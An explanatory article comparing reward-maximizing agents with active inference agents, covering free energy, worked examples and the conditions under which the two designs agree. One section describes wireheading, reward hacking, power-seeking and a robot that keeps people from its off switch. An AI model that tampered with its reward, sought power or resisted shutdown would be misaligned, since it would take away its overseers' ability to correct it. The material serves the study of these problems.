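# Minimizing Prediction Error and Maximizing Reward as Sources of Goal-Directed Behavior

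## Two ways to give an agent a goal

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions that affect what it observes next. Robot vacuum cleaners and chess programs are both agents. There are two broad ways to give an agent a goal. Its builder can give it a number to maximize, called reward, or give it a model of the world and have it act to make the model's predictions come true. For example, if the model predicts that a room will be at 20 degrees and the room is cold, the agent can make the prediction right by turning on the heating. Agents that maximize reward belong to reinforcement learning. The best-developed family of agents built around prediction is active inference, which comes from theoretical neuroscience.

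Both kinds of agent can look purposeful, and they often do the same things. But researchers developed most of the standard concerns about advanced agents with reward maximizers in mind. These concerns are that agents will tamper with their own signals, collect power, resist correction or competently pursue the wrong goal. It is not obvious which of them also apply to agents that minimize prediction error, and the question is harder because "minimizing prediction error" refers to three rather different designs.

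### Reward, return and policy

An agent rarely sees the whole state of its world. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a robot in a maze that sees only what is in front of it. The same view of a door could come from many places in the maze, and each place may require a different turn. The standard formalism therefore separates the hidden state of the world, $s_t$, from the observation it produces, $o_t$, which may be noisy. The agent uses its observations and past actions to maintain a belief, which in this literature means a probability distribution over hidden states (for example, 70 percent this corridor, 30 percent that one). A policy is the rule that turns the belief into an action, but writers on active inference use "policy" to mean a planned sequence of actions.

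Reward is a number $r_t$ that arrives at each step. The agent's target is the return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later ones usually counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so reaching it sooner gives a slightly higher return. At $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts. Since the world is uncertain, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

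Describing goals as a quantity to maximize is an old idea from economics. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles obey four axioms acts as if maximizing the expected value of some number, called utility. The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton later proposed the "reward hypothesis", that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out when this is true. The preferences must obey the same four axioms and a fifth one about time. The fifth says that putting the same event before two possible futures may shrink the preference between them, but only by a factor that depends on that event. If the preferences obey all five axioms, there is a reward that depends only on the agent's latest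 experience and reproduces them exactly. The result doesn't cover goals that break an axiom, as some attitudes to risk do.

### Surprise and free energy

The prediction side starts from a generative model, the agent's probability model of how hidden states change and produce its observations. For a single moment it is a joint distribution:

$$p(o,s) = p(o \mid s)\,p(s)$$

The term $p(s)$ is the probability of each hidden state before the agent observes anything, and $p(o \mid s)$ is the probability of each observation in that state. Over many steps, the model also needs the probability of moving from one state to another under each action. *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (Lanillos, Meo and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the generative model from the "generative process", the real mechanism that produces the data. The model drives the agent's behavior, even when it is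 wrong about the process.

Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an observation:

$$\text{surprise}(o) = -\ln p(o)$$

An observation given probability 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6 nats (units of the natural logarithm), and one given probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.7 nats. "Surprise" here does not refer to a feeling.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution $q$ is from another, $p$:

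$$D_{KL}[q \,\|\, p] = \sum_s q(s) \ln \frac{q(s)}{p(s)}$$

The KL divergence between two probability distributions is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. It isn't quite a distance, because it is not symmetric. Going from a 10/90 split to a 50/50 split gives 0.37 nats, and going the other way gives 0.51.

Computing surprise exactly means adding up over every hidden state that could have produced the observation, which is hopeless for a model of any size. Variational free energy is the workable substitute. It takes an approximate belief $q(s)$ and compares it with the generative model:

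$$F = \sum_s q(s) \ln \frac{q(s)}{p(o,s)} = D_{KL}[q(s) \,\|\, p(s \mid o)] - \ln p(o)$$

The divergence is never negative, so $F$ is never less than the surprise. The two are equal when $q$ is the correct belief given the observation.

An agent can lower $F$ by revising its beliefs or by changing what it senses. Suppose its model gives a heater a 10 percent chance of being on, and a sensor reads "warm" 90 percent of the time when the heater is on and 10 percent of the time when it is off. The model gives a "warm" reading a probability of 0.18, so the surprise of that reading is 1.71 nats. After the sensor reads "warm", Bayes' rule makes the heater as likely to be on as off. If the agent keeps its 10 percent estimate, its free energy is 2.08 nats. Revising the estimate to 50 percent lowers $F$ to 1.71, which equals the surprise, and no belief can lower it further without a different reading.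 If the agent opens a window and the sensor changes to "cool", the surprise of the new reading is only 0.20 nats.

In *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*, Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) also write free energy as complexity (how far the belief has moved from where it started) minus accuracy (how well it explains the observation). In the heater case, revising the belief raises complexity by 0.51 nats and accuracy by 0.88, so it lowers free energy.

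An agent can lower free energy by changing its beliefs or by changing what it observes. Which it does depends largely on the weight given to each belief or signal (its precision) and on which expectations the designer has fixed.

### A principle and a way to build things

Two ideas here have nearly the same mathematics, and confusing them causes a lot of trouble. One is the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's claim that any system that persists can be described as minimizing variational free energy. De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, traces it to papers that Friston published in 2005 and 2009 about information processing in the brain. It has since grown into a claim about physics. It assumes that a system's states change partly at random, that the system keeps to a characteristic set of states in the long run, and that a boundary of sensory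 and active states separates its inside from its outside. Under these assumptions, the system tends to drift back towards its more probable states, and this drift can be described mathematically as a reduction of surprise. Treating the inner states as beliefs about the outside is a further interpretation, and de Vries acknowledges that the dynamics do not require it.

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, compare the principle to the principle of least action in physics, which does not tell anyone how to throw a ball. As a piece of mathematics it is not falsifiable, they write, and a testable theory appears only when someone commits to a specific generative model. That seems right, and it limits what the principle can settle about safety. A description that fits everything that persists, which Friston, Ramstead and colleagues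 (2022), in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, extend "from rocks to rockstars", cannot by itself show what a particular robot will do when someone reaches for its off switch. (How much does follow from the principle, even for living things, is in dispute.)

Active inference, the other idea, is a family of agent designs in which perception and action both minimize a free energy. The principle doesn't specify the model, the preferences or the algorithm, so the designer has to choose them. *Behavior Generation for the Real World* (2026), a robotics tutorial, notes that one can derive many machine learning methods from the principle, along with the Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects. Active inference has been tested much less than reinforcement learning. De Vries, who argues for it, calls the engineering case "largely unvalidated" because its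 advantages have appeared in small experiments but not yet in large physical systems running in real time.

### Three designs under one name

A surprise-minimizing agent seeks observations that its own learned model finds likely, and has no fixed preference distribution. The clearest example is SMiRL, from Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*. At each step the agent receives the reward

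$$r(s_t) = \ln p_\theta(s_t)$$

where $p_\theta$ is a model of the states it has visited so far. A state with probability 0.01 pays −4.6 and one with probability 0.5 pays −0.7. The model then refits to include the new state, and the agent acts again. In Tetris, in the shooting game Doom and with a simulated humanoid at the edge of a cliff, this was enough to produce competent play and balance with no reward for the task itself. Berseth and colleagues illustrate the long view with a robot out in changing weather. Building a shelter is unfamiliar at first, but life inside it is more predictable than life outside.

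SMiRL uses ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms to maximize an unusual reward, so "reward" and "prediction error" do not correspond to two kinds of software. The source of the target matters more, and in SMiRL the target comes from the agent's own history.

Curiosity rewards do the opposite. *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a bonus equal to the surprise of the next state under the agent's model, which sends the agent where its predictions fail. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes both kinds of reward, one that penalizes the agent for surprising states and one that rewards it for them. Most work on intrinsic motivation uses curiosity rewards, so a reader who sees "prediction error" in a reinforcement learning paper should check whether the reward rises or falls with it.

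An active inference planner has a fixed target, set by a preference distribution, $C$, in which its designer specifies the states or observations the agent should bring about. Da Costa and colleagues describe this as an optimism bias, in which the model assigns preferred sensations a higher probability and the agent then acts to make them occur. The agent compares plans by their expected free energy, which combines how well a plan's outcomes fit $C$ with how much the agent stands to learn. A surprise-minimizing agent left in a cold house for long enough will learn to expect cold and therefore seek it, but a planner whose $C$ favors 20 degrees will still try to warm the house.

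Friston and colleagues say that an agent only needs to maximize the evidence for its model, which is the same as minimizing surprise. This is easy to misread without their parenthetical note that the model encodes preferences as prior beliefs, because those preferences supply the goal. De Vries counts it as an advantage that preferences are inside the model, since a reward function is outside the agent's reasoning and leaves the agent no principled way to resolve doubts about whether the reward is correct. That may be an advantage, but someone still has to choose the preferences or how the agent learns them, and it's not clear that a good preference distribution is any easier to write down than a good reward function.

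The remaining design is a system trained only to predict data. In its basic training, a language model reads text and adjusts its parameters to lower the average surprise of each next word or word fragment, using the same formula for surprise as before. Its outputs during training don't change what it reads next, so it can improve its predictions but cannot find easier text. In the heater example, it could revise its belief but could not open a window. De Vries similarly distinguishes agents in a closed loop of perception and action from "offline" systems. Today's chatbots are not pure examples, because their makers usually follow the prediction stage with reinforcement learning.

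### Four problems, with a reward maximizer as the example

Imagine a cleaning robot that earns a point for every floor tile that its software reports as clean.

Wireheading is satisfying an objective by interfering with the signal that measures it. A cleaning robot could do this by rewriting its software to always report clean tiles. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that a reward maximizer might do this because its reward function is a program that exists in the world, where the agent could tamper with it. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, which means exploiting a badly chosen reward. A robot that tips out dirt to clean it up again is reward hacking but not wireheading, because it doesn't interfere with the measurement.

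Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as survival, resources and control. The robot needs battery power whether its job is cleaning floors or painting them. The usual reference is Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The claim does not establish how far an agent would go to get these means. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that most people pursue money but very few rob banks.

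The robot also gets no reward while it is off, which gives it a reason to keep people away from the switch. Corrigibility means not resisting shutdown, correction or a change of goals by the people in charge. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which drew attention to the problem, defines a corrigible system as one that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), this definition requires more than obeying an off switch. Among other things, the agent must not deceive people and must tend to repair safety measures that break.

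Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that fitted the training data but was not the intended one. If every dirty tile in training was also dark, a cleaning robot may scrub black marble in a new building even if it is clean. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin. In new levels, the agent still got through skillfully but no longer pursued the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) widens the definition to any learning system and does not require the system to represent a goal internally or have anything like a desire, so a system trained only to predict can also qualify.

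## How a prediction becomes an action

An agent built only to reduce prediction error acts because some of its expectations resist revision. If it could revise them all, it could sit still and learn to predict whatever happened to it. Once it has revised what it can, it can remove the remaining error only by acting to change its input.

### A body at 35 degrees

Consider an agent that regulates its own temperature. Its thermometer reads $o = 35$ degrees, its model expects $e = 37$, and it has to settle on a belief $m$ about its actual temperature. Its free energy is

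$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p_o(o-m)^2 + p_e(m-e)^2\right]$$

This is variational free energy for bell-shaped distributions and a single best estimate, without the constant terms. The first squared gap is between the reading and the belief, and the second is between the belief and the expectation. The weights $p_o$ and $p_e$ are precisions. With $p_o = 1$, the thermometer is typically off by about one degree. With $p_e = 9$, the model assigns most of its probability to temperatures within about a third of a degree of 37.

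While the reading stays at 35, no belief can close both gaps. The best belief is an average, weighted by precision:

$$m = \frac{p_o\,o + p_e\,e}{p_o + p_e}$$

Action can change only the reading $o$. A small rise in $o$ lowers $F$ in proportion to $p_o(m - o)$, so the remaining gap between belief and reading drives the heating.

| Precision of the expectation ($p_e$) | Best belief ($m$) | Error left for action ($m - o$) | Final reading in a cold room |
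|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35.18 | 0.18 | 35.2 |
| 1 | 36 | 1 | 35.7 |
| 9 | 36.8 | 1.8 | 35.9 |

An agent with a strong expectation believes that it is nearly warm enough and heats about ten times as hard as one with a weak expectation, which more or less accepts that it is cold. As the agent warms up, its belief stays a little above the reading (at $p_e = 9$, a reading of 36 gives a belief of 36.9), and the heating stops when the expectation, belief and reading are all 37. If nothing opposes the heating, the agent reaches 37 at any of these precisions, but more slowly when precision is low. The last column adds a cold room that pulls the reading back with one unit of force for every degree above 35. With a weak expectation, the reading then settles only slightly above 35.

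The agent also needs a link between the error and its heater. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) describes reflexes as the proposed link in the brain. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of an arm that is already up, and reflexes contract the muscles until those sensations arrive.

So far $e$ has stayed at 37. Suppose that the heater is broken and the agent learns, replacing $e$ with its latest belief after each reading. At $p_e = 1$, the expectation falls to 36, then 35.5, then 35.25, and soon there is almost no error left to act on, even if someone repairs the heater. Higher precision only delays this. At $p_e = 9$, the expectation falls to 35.24 after twenty readings. Precision therefore determines how hard the agent pushes towards an expectation, but in this design the expectation lasts as a goal only if evidence cannot change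 it.

### The same job done with reward

A reward maximizer would usually reach 37 degrees by learning a value for each state, which is the return it expects from that state onwards. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes the usual method, temporal difference learning. After each step from a state $s$ to a state $s'$, the agent computes

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

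and moves $V(s)$ some way in the direction of $\delta$. Suppose that reaching 37 earns a reward of 1, that $\gamma = 0.9$, and that each update covers half of the error. The first time the agent warms from 35 through 36 to 37, only the state "36" gains value, rising from 0 to 0.5. On the second trip "35" rises to 0.225, because it leads to a state that now has value, and "36" rises to 0.75. Over many trips value spreads backwards from the reward, and the agent learns to prefer steps that lead to higher values.

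$\delta$ is also a prediction error, which adds to the confusion over the term. But it corrects forecasts of reward, so the agent's estimate of its own temperature can stay accurate. The agent can believe it is at 35 while valuing being at 37, whereas the free-energy agent at $p_e = 9$ has to believe it is close to 37 in order to get there.

### A car that expected to reach the top

The mountain car is a standard test in reinforcement learning. A car in a valley has to reach a spot on the right-hand hill, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up. It has to back up the opposite hill first and use the momentum. Agents that learn from reward discover this by trial and error, which can be slow. In *A theory of cerebellar learning as spike-based reinforcement learning in continuous time*, a simulated learner was stuck at the bottom in early episodes and reached the goal only after hundreds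 of them.

Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, got a simulated car up a hill after 16 training trials, with no reward signal and no learned values. They first specified where the car should end up as a narrow probability distribution centered on the parking spot at zero velocity. Then they added forces to the simulated landscape and tuned them until they carried the car to the spot and held it there. They kept these forces within the engine's limit so that the engine could later reproduce the route.

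During training the agent could not act. On each trial a random push knocked the car away, the added forces brought it back, and the agent learned to predict the motion. It had the correct form of the equations from the start and only had to learn their parameters. For the test, the experimenters removed the added forces and switched learning off and action on. The agent still expected the car to move as it had in training, and used the engine to cancel any difference between that expectation and what it sensed. The car backed up the far hill, climbed to the parking spot and kept applying a little force to avoid sliding down. An unexpected wind had very little effect because the agent canceled that too.

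Lowering the precision of the learned expectations weakened the behavior in stages. At first the car rocked back and forth until it had more than enough momentum. With less precision it wavered at the bottom of the valley, and eventually it could not overcome gravity, much as in the cold-room example in the table. Friston and colleagues liken this to the loss of movement in Parkinson's disease. They suggest that dopamine, which neuroscientists usually take to signal errors in predicted reward, may signal precision instead.

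The experimenters supplied the goal when they picked the target distribution and built a landscape to demonstrate it. They acknowledge this: "it is us that have desired states in mind, not the agent". Comparing the agent's 16 trials with the reward learner's hundreds is therefore unfair, because the reward learner had to find the route, while the agent had already been carried along it. Switching off learning probably mattered too. If the agent had kept learning in the ordinary landscape, it might well have come to expect the car to roll to the bottom and stay there.

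In later versions of the car, the goal is more explicit. The car in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* was given a cost function and used it to find the parking spot almost immediately. In *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?*, Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) wrote the parking spot into the model as a prior belief about the car's final state. They also gave the agent the rules of motion, and it had to infer a suitable series of accelerations within a single trial.

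### Value as evidence

The 2012 paper also makes the general claim that value is evidence, or more exactly, that the value of an observation is its surprise with the sign reversed. Friston and colleagues object that reward theories are circular. If optimal behavior is whatever maximizes value, and value is whatever optimal behavior maximizes, the values themselves remain unexplained. They propose to replace costs with prior beliefs under which costly states are surprising.

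They show that this can reproduce any optimal policy in the standard setting. One writes the state changes that the policy would produce into the model as prior expectations. An agent that acts to make its observations probable will then choose the same actions. But whoever writes the expectations must already have the optimal policy, so the method doesn't help find it. Explaining where values come from then requires explaining the origin of the priors.

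Friston and colleagues connect this to a result in statistics called the complete class theorem. A decision rule is optimal for at least one pairing of prior beliefs with a loss function, and often for several, if no other rule does at least as well in every case and better in some. Someone who carries an umbrella may think rain is likely or may just hate getting wet. Behavior in one situation therefore can't show whether an agent has optimistic expectations or strong preferences.

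They also argue that priors can specify movements that no value function over states can, such as the cyclic part of walking, because an agent that always moves to states of higher value can never return to where it started. This limit holds for such an agent but not for reward in general, since a reinforcement learner rewarded for forward speed can circle a track indefinitely.

### Can an expectation be a desire?

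Many philosophers hold the Humean view, named after David Hume, that action requires both a belief and a desire. The two differ in their direction of fit, meaning that a belief should change to fit the world, while the world should change to fit a desire. The free-energy agent at 35 degrees uses one number, $m$, as both its belief and its desire, though $m$ works poorly as a belief.

Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, notes where this leads if perception just is the brain's best current prediction. People would act because they hallucinate the goal and so move towards it, which Klein calls absurd. Klein's broader charge is that attempts to get motivation out of prediction alone either fit the evidence poorly or need an intractable amount of computation. (The usual illustration is a dark room, where nothing is hard to predict.)

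Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, use precision to make the same point, describing it as zero-sum. In the temperature example, an expectation with $p_e = 9$ gets 90 percent of the weight and leaves 10 percent for the thermometer. Likewise, a single state cannot represent both that a hand is by one's side and that one would like it to be on a mug. The theory's proposed solution is that the brain gives incoming sensations less weight while it acts. But people reaching for something can see an unexpected disturbance and correct for it mid-movement, which is hard to do when sensations get less weight. Yon and colleagues also cite addiction, in which people may expect no pleasure from a drug and still feel compelled to take it. They accept that some levels of the brain may not separate beliefs from desires, and object only to the claim that none do.

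Learning raises another difficulty, which Klein develops in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021). As Junker and colleagues explain it, the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" can drive action only if a long thirsty spell doesn't count as evidence against it. Yet someone who learns that the water is contaminated ought to abandon the prediction at once. Adding "unless the water is contaminated" would fix this case, but every other situation that might come up would need its own exception. If desires are separate from predictions, the person just stops wanting the water. Klein builds on David Lewis, who argued that any values can go with any beliefs. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, disputes Lewis's formal argument, but the water example does not depend on it.

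In *Beyond desire?* (2019), Andy Clark replies that desires are webs of prior beliefs and that one construct can play both roles. Junker and colleagues explain that the relevant predictions are counterfactual, about what one would observe if one acted in a certain way. This seems to help with the hallucination problem, since "I would be warm if I shivered" can be true of someone who knows that they are cold. It helps less with choice, because countless such conditionals are true at any moment and something has to select the ones worth acting on. Clark holds that precision determines this selection. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, similarly start from the idea that the brain gives some predictions priority over others. Critics can fairly ask whether a priority that tracks what matters to the agent is just a desire under another name.

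Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, defend the theory differently. Active inference has no term called "desire", but they find terms in its planning models that play the same role. Junker and colleagues largely agree, and they distinguish two theories that the debate often conflates. In one, optimistic expectations that resist revision drive action, as in the temperature example and the 2009 car. In the other, which dates from about 2015, the agent plans with a preference distribution stored separately from its beliefs about the world, so it can learn to expect blue while still preferring red.

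This seems the right way to divide the question, though the second theory gives up on explaining everything with one kind of state. That is a small loss for an engineer. The objections from Klein and from Yon and colleagues remain serious for agents of the first kind, which must misjudge their situation somewhat to change it.

Relying on prediction error also creates practical problems. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, imagines opening the front door to find an elephant. If the brain's higher levels receive only a signal that their prediction was wrong, they need many guesses to reach "elephant". A full description of the mismatch would take as much capacity as a description of the elephant. Control by error can also come too late. For example, the temperature agent starts heating only once it is cold. To put on a coat before going out, it would have to predict future errors, which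 requires planning.

### Where the fixed expectations come from

In animals, the obvious source is evolution. Friston and colleagues suggest that natural selection acts on whole models roughly as learning acts on their parameters, keeping the models that predict an animal's sensations well. Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, gives a more concrete account in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview with Filan. Kulveit guesses that evolution had already built chemical control systems for things like body temperature, and later connected a general-purpose predictor to them. On this account, the predictor receives a few signals whose expected values never update. The literature calls these "fixed priors", which Kulveit considers a "super unfortunate choice of terminology". DNA may have enough room to specify food, warmth and perhaps status, but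 it has too little to specify a career.

Learning adds more expectations to the fixed ones. Someone who has been through a few winters expects to be wearing a sweater when it is 10 degrees outside, and on Kulveit's account that expectation leads them to pick one up on the way out. The expectation is learned, but it works as a goal and serves the fixed expectation about body temperature.

In artificial agents, the designer usually supplies the fixed part as a preference distribution, a practice that *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) describes as standard in active inference. In *Homeostasis Revisited and Reformulated Through Hidden Markov Model Control*, Moreno-Bote (2026) also starts from a set of desired observations, but argues that an agent does better by maximizing their probability directly than by minimizing free energy. If that is right, the desired observations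 make the behavior goal-directed, and minimizing free energy is one of several ways to pursue them.

An agent can also learn its preferences from scratch, but the results are odd. Junker and colleagues discuss simulations from 2021 in which an agent came to prefer whatever it observed most often. They compare the agent to a visitor to Italy who orders at random, gets spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that it is a favorite and eats it for life. In simulated environments where the agent met obstacles more often than the goal, it learned to seek out the obstacles.

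## Planning by expected free energy, and when it equals maximizing reward

Unlike the temperature agent, which responds to an error it can already sense, a planner has to compare actions it has not taken. It can't compute variational free energy for them because it doesn't have the resulting observations yet. Active inference planners therefore use expected free energy, an average over the observations that the agent's model predicts for each plan. The agent picks the plan with the lowest score and either carries it out or takes only the first step before planning again. Researchers dispute whether this score follows from the free energy principle, but its relation to reward is fairly well understood. The agent does what a reward maximizer would do if its preferences are sharp enough and it uses the right kind of planning, but with softer preferences it will sometimes give up a guaranteed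 good outcome for a gamble.

### Two readings of one score

For each plan $\pi$, the agent's model predicts hidden states, $q(s \mid \pi)$, and observations, $q(o \mid \pi)$. The designer has supplied the preference distribution $C(o)$. Expected free energy is

$$G(\pi) = D_{KL}[q(o \mid \pi) \,\|\, C(o)] + \mathbb{E}_{q(s \mid \pi)}\big[H[p(o \mid s)]\big]$$

(This $G$ is different from the return $G_t$, which an agent tries to maximize.) The first term, called risk, measures how far the predicted observations are from the preferred ones. The second, called ambiguity, uses entropy, $H$, the average surprise of a distribution's own outcomes. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain and 0.69 nats for a fair coin. A plan has high ambiguity if it leads to states where the sensors are unreliable.

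The same quantity can be rearranged as

$$G(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{q(o \mid \pi)}[\ln C(o)] - \mathbb{E}_{q(o \mid \pi)}\big[D_{KL}[q(s \mid o,\pi) \,\|\, q(s \mid \pi)]\big]$$

The first term is low when the agent expects preferred outcomes. The second subtracts information gain, the amount by which the agent expects its observations to change its beliefs, so the score is lower when the agent expects to learn more.

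The heater from earlier has a sensor that is right 90 percent of the time. The agent again assigns a 10 percent probability to the heater already being on. The agent's designer has set $C$ to 80 percent "warm" and 20 percent "cool". The agent can switch the heater on or leave it alone.

| Plan | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected $-\ln C$ | Information gain | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch it on | 0.037 | 0.325 | 0.362 | 0 | 0.362 |
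| Leave it alone | 0.889 | 0.325 | 1.360 | 0.146 | 1.214 |

Risk plus ambiguity equals expected $-\ln C$ minus information gain. Leaving the heater alone provides a little information, because the next reading will help show whether it is on, whereas an agent that has just switched it on already knows. With these preferences, warmth matters far more than this information. If the designer had set $C$ to 50/50, the two actions would differ only in information gain, and leaving the heater alone would have the lower expected free energy (0.547 versus 0.693).

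Dropping terms from the score produces other well-known theories. The agent maximizes expected utility, with $\ln C$ as the utility, if the information gain term is dropped, and acts only to gain information if the preference term is dropped instead. Some proponents conclude that active inference contains expected utility theory as a special case. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (Kuhn, 2025) examines this claim from the perspective of economics.

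### Turning a reward into preferences

To compare the two kinds of agent on the same task, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, convert a reward into a preference distribution over states:

$$C_\beta(s) = \frac{e^{\beta R(s)}}{\sum_{s'} e^{\beta R(s')}}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how sharp the preferences are. If two states have rewards of 1 and 0, their preferred probabilities are 73 and 27 percent at $\beta = 1$, and 99.3 and 0.7 percent at $\beta = 5$. At $\beta = 0$ the agent has no preference between them. As $\beta$ grows without limit, all the probability moves to the state with the highest reward, or spreads equally over the states that tie for it.

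Suppose for now that the agent can see the state of the world, so there is no ambiguity and nothing hidden to infer. Putting $C_\beta$ into the risk term and dropping a constant shows that the best plan is the one that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{1}{\beta}\,H[q(s \mid \pi)]$$

The agent favors plans that have high expected reward and spread out its future states. It will give up to $1/\beta$ in expected reward for each extra nat of entropy in those states. This is distribution matching, in which the agent tries to make outcomes occur with the preferred frequencies. A plan that always produces the best outcome can fail to match those frequencies.

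Some reinforcement learning methods have similar objectives. Da Costa and colleagues mention maximum entropy methods, including Soft Actor-Critic, which is popular for controlling simulated robots and adds an entropy bonus to the reward. These methods roughly minimize the risk term, while active inference also minimizes ambiguity.

### A gamble that beats a sure thing

Consider two possible outcomes and $C = (0.7, 0.3)$. An agent can take the first outcome for certain or gamble on a 70 percent chance of the first and a 30 percent chance of the second. The sure outcome has a divergence from $C$ of $-\ln 0.7 = 0.357$. The gamble matches $C$ exactly, so its divergence is 0, and an agent that minimizes divergence gambles. An agent that maximizes the expected value of $\ln C$ takes the sure outcome, because it gets −0.357 from that and −0.611 from the gamble.

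To see the effect of $\beta$, let the rewards be $\ln 0.7$ and $\ln 0.3$, so that $\beta = 1$ gives the same preferences as before.

| $\beta$ | $C_\beta$ | Score of the sure outcome | Score of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.357 | 0 | Gamble |
| 2.4 | 0.88 / 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | Either |
| 5 | 0.986 / 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.674 | Sure outcome |

The gamble has 0.254 less expected reward than the sure outcome, but 0.611 nats more entropy. At $\beta = 1$, that entropy is equivalent to 0.611 in reward, which exceeds the loss, so the agent that minimizes expected free energy takes the gamble. At $\beta = 5$, it is equivalent to only 0.122, and both agents take the sure outcome.

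Raising $\beta$ shrinks the disagreement but never eliminates it. At $\beta = 5$ the agent would still prefer a 98.6 percent chance of the first outcome to a guarantee of it. This could matter in practice if, for example, the designer of a surgical robot sets $C$ to 99 percent "patient recovers" and 1 percent "patient dies", meaning only that recovery is much better. Certain recovery scores 0.010 and an operation with a 1 percent risk of death scores 0, so the robot chooses the riskier operation. The designer has to remember that the agent will treat the probabilities in $C$ as frequencies to aim for.

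The agent in this example can match its preferred frequencies only if chance affects the outcomes of its plans. If it can only choose between the first outcome for certain and the second for certain, their scores are 0.357 and 1.204, and it always chooses the first. Some active inference agents also choose at random between plans, with probabilities proportional to $e^{-G}$. Such an agent would match its preferred frequencies even when each plan's outcome is certain, taking the first outcome 70 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, because $e^{-0.357} = 0.7$ and $e^{-1.204} = 0.3$.

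### Why this breaks expected utility theory

The expected utility of a gamble is an average over its outcomes, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. An expected-utility maximizer therefore never prefers a gamble to its best outcome, but the distribution matcher does.

The agent's preferences violate independence, one of the four axioms that von Neumann and Morgenstern used. Independence requires that someone who prefers A to B keeps that preference when both are mixed with the same option in the same proportions. The agent prefers the first outcome (A) to the second (B). Giving each a weight of 30 percent and adding a 70 percent chance of A turns the first into A for certain and the second into the 70/30 gamble. Independence therefore requires the agent to prefer the certain outcome, but it prefers the gamble. No assignment of utilities to the two outcomes can reproduce both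 preferences.

A reward can still reproduce the distribution matcher's choices if the reward depends on more than the outcome. In a fully observed world, the entropy of the next state is a fixed number for each state and action. An ordinary reward maximizer will therefore make the same choices if we add a bonus of $0.611/\beta$ to its usual reward for choosing the gamble and no bonus for choosing the sure outcome. When the state is hidden, the right bonus depends on what the agent believes at the time, so the reward has to be a function of beliefs.

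Minimizing the risk term does not always make an agent cautious, as Kuhn shows, although proponents connect the term with risk aversion. A paraglider can climb a mountain 1 kilometer high with a 60 percent chance of success, or one 1.5 kilometers high with a 40 percent chance. Failure means ending up in a chasm, with a reward of zero. Both plans have an expected reward of 0.6 and the same entropy, so an active inference agent is indifferent between them at every value of $\beta$. A cautious person would choose the lower mountain. Economists have long represented such caution with a utility function that rises more and more slowly as the reward grows. If utility is the square root of height, for example, the expected utility is 0.60 for the lower mountain and 0.49 for the higher one.

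Kuhn also makes the connection in the other direction, starting from utility maximization. An agent with limited capacity to work out the consequences of its actions can maximize expected utility minus a penalty for the information it processes. If its preferences over states don't depend on how it reached them, this agent minimizes the same divergence as an active inference agent in a fully observed world. When states are hidden, the two scores differ by the ambiguity term, which Kuhn's bounded agent does not penalize. On this view, a preference for spread-out outcomes could be a sign of limited deliberation, though the surgical robot's choice would still be no better for the patient.

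### What happens as preferences sharpen

Da Costa and colleagues prove several results about the limit in which $\beta$ grows without bound and the agent's preferences become infinitely sharp. They assume that the agent knows the reward and how the world responds to its actions, infers the state of the world exactly, and plans a finite number of steps ahead. One result is that any fixed sequence of actions that minimizes expected free energy in this limit also maximizes expected reward among fixed sequences, even when states are hidden.

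But the best fixed sequence may be worse than a policy that reacts to what happens. Suppose an agent chooses a door and then a button. Door A leads at random to a red room or a blue room. In the red room, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives nothing. In the blue room, the rewards are reversed. Door B leads to a room where either button gives 0.6. An agent that can see which room it is in should take door A and earn 1 every time. A sequence fixed in advance, such as "door A, then left", hits the wrong button half the time and earns only 0.5 on average. An agent that compares only fixed sequences would therefore choose door B.

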